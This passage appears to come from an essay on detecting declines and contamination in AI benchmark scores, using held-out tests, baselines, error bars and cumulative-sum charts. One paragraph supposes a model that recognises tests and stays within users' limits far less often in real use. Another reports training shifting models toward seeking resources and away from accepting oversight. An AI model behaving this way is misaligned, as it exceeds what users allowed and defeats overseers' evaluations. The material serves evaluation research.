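| Harder private test | The model has got worse at work that the headline test is too easy to cover | Mostly that the test is harder, so only a change in the gap matters | The reason for the change |
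| Stream of new questions | The headline test has gone out of date, or its old questions have leaked | The model does worse on recent material, or this batch happens to be harder | A slow decline, if difficulty varies between batches |

Any of the three can catch a decline in the deployed system if the evaluator runs it on the service customers use. Running two together helps identify the cause. Suppose a model has a headline score of 90 percent, and at publication it scores 88 on a private twin and 70 on a harder test. If both held-out scores fall by 6 points the next month, something has probably happened to the whole system. If only the harder score falls, the model has got worse at difficult work. If the next version has a headline score of 95 but the same two held-out scores, its developer has probably tuned it to the public questions or trained it on them.

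### Comparisons of public and private scores

GSM1k was an early and well-known twin. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and runs evaluations, wrote about a thousand new grade-school math problems to match the public GSM8K. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both. Both tests are now easy for leading models, so GSM1k is interesting mainly for its method.

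*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) applied a random split to a much harder test. Each of its 1,000 tasks requires a model to pick the right outside tools, such as a search engine or a database, and combine what they return. The team published 500 tasks, kept 500 private and tested 20 models on all of them. Public scores minus private scores ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models.

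Bandi and colleagues publish these gaps as an audit signal and warn against reading them as proof of contamination. That caution seems right. A random split can leave one half a few points easier, which would explain why nearly every model did better on the public half. A difference in difficulty doesn't as easily explain why the gap was twice as large for OpenAI's models as for open-source ones, but the two halves might also differ in the mix of tasks that suit each company's models. An evaluator could test this by running both halves on models finished before the public half came out. Those models can't have trained on it, so their gap would show how much easier the public half is.

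The mathematics test FrontierMath produced a gap in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, with solutions, while Epoch held out the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 problems (18 percent) and 10 of the 20 held-out problems (50 percent). Epoch found no evidence of over-fitting. But a gap this large suggests that the held-out problems were easier for this model, in which case the comparison could have missed a modest benefit from access.

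The 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge shows that a small average gap can be misleading too. Teams built AI agents to diagnose and maintain industrial equipment, improving how the agent planned its work in one track and how it executed a plan in the other. The organizers then ran each team's best public entry on hidden scenarios with unfamiliar types of equipment. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares the public and hidden results. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

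| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In planning, scores fell by 11 points, but the order of the teams stayed fairly similar. In execution, the average barely changed, but a team's public score did not predict its hidden one. The evidence is limited because each phase had only 11 scenarios. The public leader in execution fell from 73 to 45 percent by failing three more scenarios. Every team also had to use the same language model, so the real differences between entries may have been small enough for chance to reorder them. But planning had just as few scenarios and still showed a clear relationship between public and hidden scores, so chance may not be the whole explanation.

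The best-developed example of a stream is ArxivRoll, which Liang, Yu and colleagues describe in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* Every six months, a program writes a new test from recent research papers. The model must put a passage's shuffled sentences in order, restore missing sentences, or identify the passage that comes next. After each round, the team publishes the questions and marks them as expired. When the program regenerated the computer science questions 32 times from the same papers, a small model's scores had a standard deviation of less than one point. Automatic question-writing can therefore be steady enough for a repeated measure.

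The gap that Liang and colleagues calculate is harder to trust. For each pair of tests it is

2 × (public − private) ÷ (public + private),

so scores of 60 and 30 percent give 0.67. They read a high value as a sign of contamination. But the public tests are ordinary exams in a subject and the private ones are exercises in arranging text, so much of the difference may come from the task. The format probably matters as well. The evaluation cut off answers after 50 tokens, or a few dozen words, and looked for an exact match. Qwen3-14B got 4.7 percent on the computer science ordering questions, while the smaller Qwen3-8B got 31.0 percent. If there are four options, as in the paper's own example, guessing would get about 25 percent. A score near 5 percent looks more like a model whose answers the grader couldn't read than one that did not understand the passages.

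### When practice raises the private score too

Developers usually search their training data for test questions and delete the ones they find, but many of these searches only find matching strings of words, so they miss questions with the same content in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, call this soft contamination. They looked for it in the published training data of Olmo 3. Every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, had at least one near-duplicate, and so did 76 percent of a set of competition problems from the website Codeforces. They searched all of the fine-tuning data but only 1 percent of the main training data, so the true share for Codeforces is probably higher.

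They then measured what near-duplicates do to scores. They chose MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries, because they had found no duplicates of it in Olmo's data. They split 250 questions into two halves and generated four near-duplicates of each question in one half, 500 in all. They trained one copy of the model on 10,000 clean examples and another on the same examples with 500 of them replaced by the near-duplicates, a rate based on what they had found for MBPP.

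The second copy did better than the first on the half it had practiced, as expected, but also on the other half. Two models from the Qwen family gave similar results. The last column below is the gain on the practiced half minus the gain on the other half, which is the part of the inflation that a private twin would detect.

| Model | Gain on the practiced half | Gain on the unseen half | Gap a twin would show |
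|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (7B) | 16.9 points | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 13.2 points | 9.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 15.3 points | 11.4 points | 3.9 points |

A private twin can therefore miss most of the inflation it was built to find. An evaluator using a 5-point threshold would barely catch the Olmo case and would miss both Qwen models. When Spiesberger and colleagues gave Olmo a heavier dose by fine-tuning it on near-duplicates alone, accuracy rose from 66 percent to about 86 percent on both halves, so a twin would have shown no gap.

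Exact copies are easier to detect in some models than in others. At the realistic dose, they added almost nothing to Olmo's score on the unseen half, so a twin would have shown nearly all of the inflation. In the Qwen models, exact copies raised the unseen scores too.

Whether it is fair to call this inflation depends on how far the learning carries over to other tasks. Olmo surely learned something, because it did better on questions it had never seen. But its score on True Detective, another test built on mysteries, stayed flat, so it seems to have learned how MuSR questions work rather than how to solve mysteries in general. A customer whose work closely resembled MuSR would still benefit.

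Other tests gave mixed results. Fine-tuning on near-duplicates of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, hardly improved the score on that test, and one version of the near-duplicates lowered it. Fine-tuning on near-duplicates of MBPP raised the score on a separate programming test from 55 to 67 percent, which looks more like real skill. All of these experiments used small models, so the effect in leading models could be larger or smaller.

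Ideally, the harder test comes from a different source than the headline benchmark, with different authors and a different format, so that practice on one helps less with the other. However, the two scores then differ for more reasons, which makes the baseline gap between them harder to interpret.

### Faults in the held-out test

Even experts write wrong answer keys. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives an original estimate that 7 percent of problems were faulty, counting ambiguous questions, wrong answers and broken checking programs. After an audit, Epoch released a new version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. The corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's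 *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

Wrong answer keys lower a good model's score more than a bad one's. Suppose 10 percent of the keys are wrong, and a model never gives the wrong answers in those keys. A model that can solve 40 percent of the problems loses 4 points, and one that can solve 90 percent loses 9. The held-out score therefore rises more slowly than ability. Correcting the keys raises the score and narrows the gap even though the model hasn't changed, so the evaluator also needs to rescore old results.

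Strong models can help find the errors. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch found two faulty problems for which the model should have received credit. But an evaluator who rechecks only the answers marked wrong will find only the errors that lower models' scores. Checking a random sample of the answers marked right would correct for this.

Answer keys also go out of date. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) rechecked their earlier test of Thai law after two years and found that 2.3 percent of its legal citations no longer matched the law, including one on the minimum age for marriage. A model that knew the new law could lose marks for a correct answer. Their new test takes questions from decided court cases and grades each answer by the law in force on the day of the decision.

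Many harder tests have no single right answer, so evaluators use another AI model as the judge. Bandi and colleagues had three models grade the same answers. The average pass rate was 65.4 percent with the most generous judge and 62.3 percent with the strictest. For individual models, the choice of judge moved the score by 2.1 to 4.6 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second, third or fifth depending on the judge. Changing the judge could therefore move a score by most of a 5-point threshold. If the evaluator has to replace a judge, the old and new judges should both grade the same set of saved answers so that the evaluator can measure the difference.

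Leaks are hard to avoid because using the test can expose its questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that people who sit an exam remember only some of the questions, while a commercial AI model receives every question in full through its developer's servers. The developer may record them. An evaluator can ask for a contract that forbids this or, if the developer publishes the weights, run the model on machines other than the developer's.

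The developer may also own the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions, owns them and has access to them and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. Most of the benchmark was therefore hidden from the public and other developers but not from OpenAI, so only the holdout questions could serve as a held-out measure for OpenAI's models.

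A model might also recognize that it is taking a test. This probably matters little for a mathematics problem, where the model has no obvious reason to answer differently, but it matters much more for a test of behavior, such as whether a model stays within the limits a user has set. Suppose a model stays within those limits in 99 percent of tests but only 90 percent of real tasks. The headline and held-out scores would both be 99 percent, so the gap between them would be zero. Harder questions would not fix this, so the evaluator would need tests that look like ordinary requests, or records of how the model behaved in real use.

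Finally, a hard test can become easy. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, or 31 percent, and the later GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent. Some of the rise may come from the corrected answer keys. As scores on both tests approach 100 percent, the gap between them shrinks toward zero. The evaluator then needs a new test, even though a shrinking gap would be reassuring in a fund.

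### The dispute over private tests

The argument for secrecy is that a developer can't train on questions it doesn't have. Truong and colleagues add an economic argument that a developer has to spread its effort over the whole skill if it doesn't know which questions will count, or how much. This assumes that developers respond to a known test by gaming it. If they respond by making the model better, openness may work as well or better.

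When a test is secret, outsiders can't spot a bad answer key, tell whether the test measures what its name suggests, or check whether the evaluator favors a client. Truong and colleagues worry that the training data Scale AI sells may resemble the questions on its private leaderboards, which would give its customers an advantage.

Some researchers therefore want everything made public, with a steady supply of new questions to limit contamination. Others would accept less scrutiny to get less contaminated results. Truong and colleagues propose publishing a test's design, which explains what the test measures and gives evidence that it does so. They would hide its content, including the questions, the answers and the scoring formula.

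Hiding a side test's formula seems like a mistake. If crossing a threshold has consequences, readers should be able to see how the evaluator arrived at the number, and publishing the formula doesn't reveal any questions. An evaluator could also publish old questions after their last use, as ArxivRoll does, so that outsiders can eventually check the answer keys. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the question file beforehand would let outsiders confirm that nobody had altered it.

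Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, question whether privacy protects a test at all. They looked at how tightly the best models' scores bunch together on 60 benchmarks. Their index is

exp(−R²),

where R is the lead of the best model over the fifth-best, divided by the statistical uncertainty in that lead. The index approaches 1 as the test stops separating the top models. On a 400-question test, scores of 95 and 93 percent for the first and fifth models give 0.93, while scores of 80 and 60 percent give 0.14. (To keep very large tests from dominating, the formula treats 400 questions as if they were 20.) Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or more, and private ones were no better than public ones.

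Only four of the 60 were private, however, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Bunching is also a different problem from contamination, because five excellent models will bunch near the top of a test even if it is secret. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that secrecy keeps a test useful for longer, but it does not show that secrecy fails to prevent memorization. More practically, it found that benchmarks with more questions tended to separate the top models better.

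Dave and colleagues' simulated market raises another doubt, though it depends heavily on how they built the simulation. Six AI companies compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds. Each company's model has a level of ability in each of six areas, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety, and each benchmark weights those areas differently. Keeping benchmarks private narrowed the gap between score and customer satisfaction on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. The exceptions were the benchmarks for instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

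The simulation does not model leaked questions directly. Making a benchmark private mainly means changing the weights it gives to different skills, and that one change represents memorization, tuning to the test and harder questions together. When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and changed only the reporting, the consistent pattern disappeared. The result therefore concerns private tests that measure a different mix of skills. Published scores in the simulation also can never fall, so it can't show whether a private test would catch a decline.

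The mechanism could still operate in a real test. Suppose a model scores 50 on medical knowledge and 70 on reasoning. It would score 57 on a public medical test that weights the two at 65 and 35 percent, and 60 on a private version that weights them equally, although it knows no more medicine. An evaluator writing harder medical questions might shift the weight toward reasoning by accident, since one easy way to make a question harder is to add reasoning steps. If evaluators published the intended mix of skills for both tests, outside experts could object to the mix without seeing the questions.

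## Measuring the gap and setting the threshold

Unlike a fund's share price and shadow price, which should agree, a headline score and a harder held-out score should differ. If they agreed, the evaluator would have to ask whether the held-out questions were too easy or had leaked.

The evaluator therefore needs to know how far the gap has moved from its baseline:

departure = (headline now − held-out now) − baseline gap.

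A hypothetical model scores 90 percent on 2,000 public questions and 55 percent on 400 held-out ones, so its baseline gap is 35 points. If the held-out score later falls to 50 percent and the public score stays the same, the gap is 40 points and the departure from the baseline is 5 points.

If the published figure stays at 90 percent, it cancels out of the formula, and the departure equals the fall in the held-out score. The headline term matters only when the published figure changes, usually because a new version has replaced the old one.

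*CleanScore* reports an experiment that shows why the baseline gap must be subtracted. The researchers trained a model on the public wording of 100 grade-school math questions and kept another 100 as a control. Before the training, the model scored 2.5 points lower on the public wording than on fresh wording in both groups. Afterward, the gap was +4.0 points for the leaked questions and still −2.5 for the control. Assuming a baseline of zero would therefore have put the change in the gap at 4 points instead of 6.5. Even the 6.5-point change captured only part of the leak's effect. Scores on the public wording rose 15 points in the leaked group and fell 9 in the control, a difference of 24 points.

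### Estimating the baseline gap

The simplest baseline is the gap in the week of publication, but one unlucky set of questions that week would distort every later comparison. An average over the first month is steadier but still assumes that the model was working properly during that month. A fault present at launch would be included in the baseline, so later comparisons would not reveal it.

Those early weeks are also a good time to measure the noise directly. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, does this with a "null test", which compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. Because the model is the same, the size of any difference between the samples is a measure of the noise.

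Earlier models can supply a baseline for a new model that has no history yet. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) gives a method for this. It compares many standard models on a familiar test and on a second test with different images, and defines β(x) as the accuracy to expect on the second test from a model that scores x on the first. A model's "effective robustness" is its actual accuracy on the second test minus β(x). The departure is this difference with the sign reversed.

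The expected gap can differ between models. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) plots models' accuracy on new test sets for two image benchmarks against their accuracy on the original test sets. The slope was 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. A model that scored 10 points higher than another on the original CIFAR-10 test typically scored 17 points higher on the new one, so its gap was 7 points smaller.

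A straight line can't hold all the way to 100 percent. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) reports that the relationship is linear across many datasets after a *logit* transformation, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. The baseline is then

logit(expected held-out score) = w × logit(headline score) + b.

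Suppose earlier models give a slope w of 1 and a line that passes through the invented model's two scores:

| Headline score | Expected held-out score | Baseline gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 35% | 45 points |
| 90% | 55% | 35 points |
| 95% | 72% | 23 points |
| 98% | 87% | 11 points |

An evaluator who kept the 35-point baseline for a new version with a headline score of 95 percent would accept a held-out score of 60, although results from earlier models suggest 72. But the curve is steep at high headline scores. At 95 percent, a one-point error in the headline score moves the expected held-out score by about 4 points, so a few wrong answer keys in the public test could produce a departure from the expected score.

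Some language-model tests also show a regular relationship between public and private scores. In *GreekMMLU* (2026), a set of exam questions in Greek, the correlation across models was about 0.99. Even so, individual models scatter around the fitted line by about 14 percent of the spread between models. If private scores typically vary by 15 points from model to model, the usual error in predicting a private score from a public one is about 2 points.

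The baseline may not be zero even between two halves of one benchmark, and *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) warns that differences between the halves can trigger a contamination detector. The baseline can also be negative. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules, and they scored on average 3.8 points lower on the public questions than on the held-out ones.

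The choice of earlier models for the baseline matters as much as the arithmetic. Bandi and colleagues, who compared public and private halves of one test, treated any gap above 6 points as a reason for an audit. Every OpenAI model they tested had a gap between 7.0 and 9.6 points. None would have looked unusual against a baseline made from OpenAI's own earlier models. Skipping the audit would be correct if the public half happened to suit OpenAI's models, but a mistake if OpenAI had trained all of them on similar questions.

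Uncontaminated reference models are scarce. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* examined 12 models and 11 benchmarks, and for 9 of the benchmarks it found no model whose training data ended before the benchmark came out. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) avoided this shortage in *GIM* by testing models on all 820 of their reasoning problems before releasing 615 of them.

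### One scale for both tests

*Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, can restore a baseline of zero. It places each model's ability and each question's difficulty on a single scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. Two tests of unequal difficulty should then give the same estimate of a model's ability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a simplified version to whole benchmarks:

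score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Capabilities Index.

For the invented model, let both slopes be 1 and the headline test's difficulty be 0. A score of 90 percent then implies a capability of 2.2. If results from earlier models put the held-out test's difficulty at 2.0, a score of 55 percent on it also implies 2.2. The two estimates agree, as a fund's two valuations should. If the held-out score falls to 50 percent, the capability estimate from that test drops to 2.0, and the gap is 0.2 units.

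This works only to the extent that a single number can describe what a model can do. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. If the headline measure were a coding test and the held-out measure were an image test, a Claude model would show a gap from the first day, even though nothing had gone wrong.

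New and difficult tests are a more awkward problem, because held-out measures are usually both new and difficult. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests because few models have done well on them. If it does, the expected held-out score will be too low, and a model that has got worse may look normal.

The GIM team works with individual questions instead of benchmark averages. Its formula also includes a term for how lenient each AI judge is, because the five judges differed by up to 8.2 points on the same answers. An evaluator who has to change judges could use such a term to keep the old baseline. But estimating each question's difficulty takes a lot of data. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that a few questions can't give a reliable signal when a model's answers vary a lot between attempts.

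I expect a plain baseline in percentage points to be enough for most evaluators who are checking one unchanged model name from week to week. The common scale is worth the added complexity when the model, the questions or the judge has to change.

### How far the scores move by chance

A test samples a few questions from the many that the evaluator could have asked. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on an endless supply of similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for questions marked right or wrong:

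standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For the invented model:

- headline: √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.7 points
- held-out: √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 400) ≈ 2.5 points

The standard error of the gap is √(0.7² + 2.5²), or about 2.6 points. Nearly all of it comes from the held-out test, so an evaluator with money for more questions should add them to that test.

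Suppose the held-out score then falls from 55 to 50 percent. If the evaluator wrote 400 fresh questions for the second week, both weeks' sampling errors affect the change, so its standard error is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points. The fall is only 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a fall at least that large in about one in 13 comparisons.

Asking the same 400 questions removes the luck of the draw. Suppose 8 percent of the answers go from right to wrong and 3 percent go from wrong to right. That is 32 questions lost and 12 gained, for the same net fall of 5 points. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, give the variance of the change per question as

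0.08 + 0.03 − (0.08 − 0.03)² = 0.1075.

Dividing the variance by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the fall is now three standard errors. Their preferred test uses only the 44 answers that changed. If each change were equally likely to be for better or worse, 32 or more of the 44 would be for the worse in only about one in 550 comparisons.

Changed answers are evidence of decline only if more of them flip from right to wrong than from wrong to right. When Kübler and colleagues reran a model, or moved it to different hardware or software, 1.3 to 2.8 percent of its answers flipped between right and wrong with no significant loss of accuracy.

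Repeating questions also helps less when a new model replaces the old one, because two different models disagree on more questions than two runs of the same model do. Wang found that on many tests, the difference between two models has about the same standard error as one model's score, which here would be 2.5 points.

Asking each question several times and averaging the results can greatly reduce the difference in scores needed to tell two models apart. Wang's example is HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. An evaluator who tested two models on separate sets of that size would need a difference of about 11 points to reach the usual standard of significance. Using the same questions for both models lowers that to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

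All these figures assume the questions are independent. If the 400 held-out questions came from 100 documents, four per document, a model that misread one document might miss all four questions about it. Miller found that accounting for such groups made the standard error about three times larger on one reading test.

The baseline has its own error. With fresh questions every week, the standard error of a later score's difference from the baseline is 3.5 points if the baseline is one week's score and 2.8 points if it is a four-week average. Averaging more weeks can't reduce it below 2.5 points, the standard error of the current week's score.

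The score needs an error bar even in a week when it shows no visible change. If the held-out score on fresh questions is 55 percent again, the evaluator still can't rule out a fall of almost 7 points. Kaplan recommends stating the largest change that can't be ruled out, which is more informative than "no change detected".

### Choosing the threshold

An evaluator could set the threshold by noise alone, say at two standard errors. For the invented model, that is about 7 points with fresh questions and 3 with repeated ones. But the threshold would then depend on the size of the test. An evaluator who used only 100 fresh questions would get a threshold of 14 points, so a less precise test would produce fewer breaches. With a very large test, even a tiny fall could breach the threshold. Kübler and colleagues detected a fall of 0.79 points using about 25,000 questions. The fall was almost certainly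 real, but many users wouldn't care about one that small.

The smallest harmful decline is a better starting point for the threshold. If a company gives the model 1,000 hard tasks a month, a 5-point fall means about 50 more failures for its staff to find and repair. A hospital and a marketing agency will disagree about whether that is tolerable. A public report has many kinds of readers, so its evaluator may not be able to choose one figure for all of them.

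A more objective threshold is the fall in score that would make the report's published claim false. Suppose the report ranks the invented model above a rival that scores 52 percent on the held-out test. A fall of 3 points would change the ranking. If the report claims only that the model solves at least half of the hard questions, the score can fall by 5 points and the claim still holds. Setting the threshold this way is closest to the fund's logic, since half a cent is the deviation at which the share price no longer rounds to a dollar. It also forces the evaluator to write down what people should conclude from the headline score.

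I think the evaluator should decide what size of fall matters based on harm or the published claim, then use the noise to work out how many questions are needed to detect it.

 

A common standard is a test that detects the fall 80 percent of the time and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of comparisons. To meet that standard, the test needs a fall of about 2.8 standard errors.

| Fall that matters | Repeated questions needed | Fresh questions needed each week |
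|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 340 | about 1,560 |
| 3 points | about 950 | about 4,330 |

The repeated-question figures assume that 11 percent of answers change, as in the example.

The threshold itself should be lower than the fall that matters. If the true fall is exactly 5 points, the measured fall will be above 5 about half the time and below it the other half, so a 5-point threshold would miss half of such declines. To catch four in five, the evaluator has to act on a smaller measured fall:

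| With 400 held-out questions | Repeated | Fresh |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold that catches a true 5-point fall four times in five | 3.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Chance of a false alarm in one comparison | about 1.5% | about 28% |

A false-alarm rate of 28 percent might be acceptable if a breach only led someone to run more questions, but it would be far too high if a breach meant withdrawing the score. Ho and colleagues faced a similar choice with a method for detecting sudden accelerations in AI progress, which gave false alarms in 38 percent of simulations on average. They recommend using it with other evidence to flag cases for investigation. The rates in the table are for a single comparison, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with repeated weekly checks.

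An evaluator can't copy the fund's threshold of half of one percent. On 400 questions, half a percentage point is two answers, and with fresh questions, an unchanged model would show a fall larger than that in about 44 percent of comparisons. Detecting a half-point fall reliably would take about 156,000 fresh questions a week, or about 34,000 repeated ones. A fund can use such a small threshold because it values its whole portfolio, while an evaluator tests only a sample of what a model can do.

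### When the gap misleads

Suppose an update lowers both of the invented model's scores by 5 points, to 85 and 50 percent. If the evaluator reruns the headline test and publishes the new figure, the gap is still 35 points and the departure is zero. The logit curve is even more misleading, because it gives an expected held-out score of about 43 percent for a headline score of 85 percent, so the model appears to be doing 7 points better than expected. Comparing the held-out score with the old published figure of 90 percent would reveal the decline, but only until the evaluator replaced that figure.

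In another case, the headline score rises from 90 to 95 percent and the held-out score stays at 55. The departure is 5 points against the fixed baseline and 17 against the curve. People who use the model for hard work have lost nothing. The developer may have trained on the public questions, or the model may have improved at easy tasks. A breach is a good reason to examine the headline score, but a notice that the model had got worse would be wrong. An evaluator should therefore publish both scores with the departure, so that readers can see which one changed.

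A large drop in one subject can also go undetected, because the gap averages over all subjects. If 40 of the 400 held-out questions concern drug interactions and the model's correct answers on them drop from 22 to 6, the held-out score falls by only 4 points, which is within a 5-point threshold.

Kaplan encountered this problem when testing whether harmful training data had changed models' behavior. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behavior did not move, although two of them, seeking extra resources and accepting human oversight, shifted clearly. The way people run a model can also hide a change. One model that reasoned before answering looked normal even when three-quarters of its added training examples were harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share grew.

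Checking each group separately would catch these cases, but ten groups also give ten chances of a false alarm. Kübler and colleagues' "max drop" test accounts for this by comparing the largest fall in any group, relative to its noise, with simulations of how large that fall would be if nothing had changed. Each group also needs enough questions. In Jarmak's example, 2 percent of the items in a workload contain defects, so a representative sample of 100 has only two, and missing one changes the detection rate by 50 points. Sampling 40 items of each type gives a usable figure for each, and the evaluator can reweight these figures to get the overall score.

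### A floor for the held-out score

A fund's share price is fixed at $1.00, so a limit of 50 basis points on the gap also sets a minimum of $0.9950 for the shadow price. In an AI report the headline score can move, so it and the value it is checked against can both fall without the gap exceeding its limit.

Resetting the baseline makes this worse. Suppose a developer releases five versions in a row, each 4 points worse than the last on the held-out test, and the evaluator resets the baseline each time. No version breaches a 5-point threshold, but the held-out score has fallen from 55 to 35 percent.

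The held-out score therefore needs its own floor, which stays the same when the baseline changes. The evaluator can take this floor from the published claim. If the report recommends the invented model for work in which it must solve at least half of the hard problems, the floor is 50 percent, regardless of the headline score and the gap. Important subgroups can have their own floors. If the evaluator replaces the held-out questions, they must adjust the floor for the difficulty of the new ones, which is another use for a common scale.

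Epstein has a sensible rule for applying a floor to a noisy score. It uses the whole 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true scores that fit the result reasonably well. The model fails if the interval is entirely below the floor and passes if it is entirely above. If the interval crosses the floor, the result is inconclusive and the evaluator has to add questions.

With a floor of 50 percent and 400 questions, the invented model clearly passes at 55 percent or more and clearly fails at 45 percent or less. Its original score only just passes. Pooling four weeks of fresh questions would narrow the uncertain range to about 47.5 to 52.5 percent, but the answer would take longer.

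Epstein's own floor also shows how easily such a number can change. The original plan, written before any model had run, set it at 90 percent. Epstein raised it to 95 percent after seeing results, reasoning that one error in ten is too many for rules that decide a patient's subsidy or vaccine, and disclosed the change. The best model scored 92.7 percent, with an interval from 87.1 to 96.0, so the verdict is "can't tell" under either floor. If a larger test had narrowed the interval, the same change could have turned a pass into a fail.

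## Checking every week without false alarms or a worn-out test

A weekly side test makes 52 comparisons a year, and this repetition causes two problems. A model that has not changed will eventually score badly one week by chance. And a developer that keeps learning the results can gradually fit its models to the test questions without ever seeing them.

### Fifty-two chances of a false alarm

If each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

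1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93 percent.

Weekly checks produce an average of 2.6 false alarms a year. Checks that share a baseline are not fully independent, because a baseline that is too high by luck makes every later week look bad. Some models would then get many false alarms and others none, but the average would stay the same.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated streams of AI evaluations in which nothing changed. A standard 5 percent significance test on recent results, repeated after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the streams on one dataset and 67 percent on another. Li describes this test as the usual industry practice.

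The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the 52 checks, which leaves about 0.1 percent for each. The invented model's held-out score of 55 percent has a standard error of 2.5 points on 400 fresh questions, so its measured score would have to fall almost 8 points to raise an alarm. A true fall of 5 points would raise one in only about one week in seven. Most of the lost sensitivity comes from judging each week without the results from earlier weeks.

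### Adding up small shortfalls

Factories have long used a *cumulative-sum chart*, which adds up small shortfalls until they amount to strong evidence. Each week the evaluator calculates

new total = old total + (baseline − score) − allowance,

and resets the total to zero if it is negative. An alarm sounds when the total passes a limit. The allowance keeps ordinary noise from building up.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, uses an allowance of half a standard error and a limit of five standard errors. For the invented model, those are 1.25 and 12.5 percentage points. In the example below, the model's true accuracy drops from 55 to 50 percent at the start of week 5.

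| Week | Held-out score | Shortfall from 55 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0% | −2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 53.5% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 51.75% | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 56.5% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 51.0% | 4.0 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 48.5% | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 52.0% | 3.0 | 9.75 |
| 8 | 49.5% | 5.5 | 14.0 (alarm) |

No single week is remarkable, since even the worst, week 6, is only 2.6 standard errors below the baseline. But four poor weeks in a row are unlikely to be due to chance. The chart also helps to show when the fall began and how large it is. The total last left zero in week 5, and the average score since then is 50.25 percent.

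The next table gives the average number of weekly tests up to and including the one that sets off an alarm. The last two columns convert the textbook's figures to the invented model.

| True fall | Weekly cut-off of 4.1 points (5% false alarms) | Weekly cut-off of 7.5 points | Cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 370 | 465 |
| 1.25 points | 8 | 155 | 38 |
| 2.5 points | 4 | 44 | 10 |
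| 5 points | 1.6 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 7.5 points | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The 4.1-point cut-off is fast, but it gives a false alarm about every 20 weeks. The chart detects a 2.5-point fall four times as fast as the 7.5-point cut-off and gives fewer false alarms. It is slightly slower to detect very large falls, so quality engineers often use a chart and a cut-off together. The last two columns count alarms for both rises and falls. An evaluator who watches only for falls would get about half as many false alarms, which with the chart means roughly a 5 percent chance of one in a year.

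The allowance should be half the fall that the evaluator most wants to catch. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that this choice gives the shortest average delay among charts with the same average time between false alarms. An evaluator who cares mainly about 5-point falls would use an allowance of 2.5 points, with a lower limit to match.

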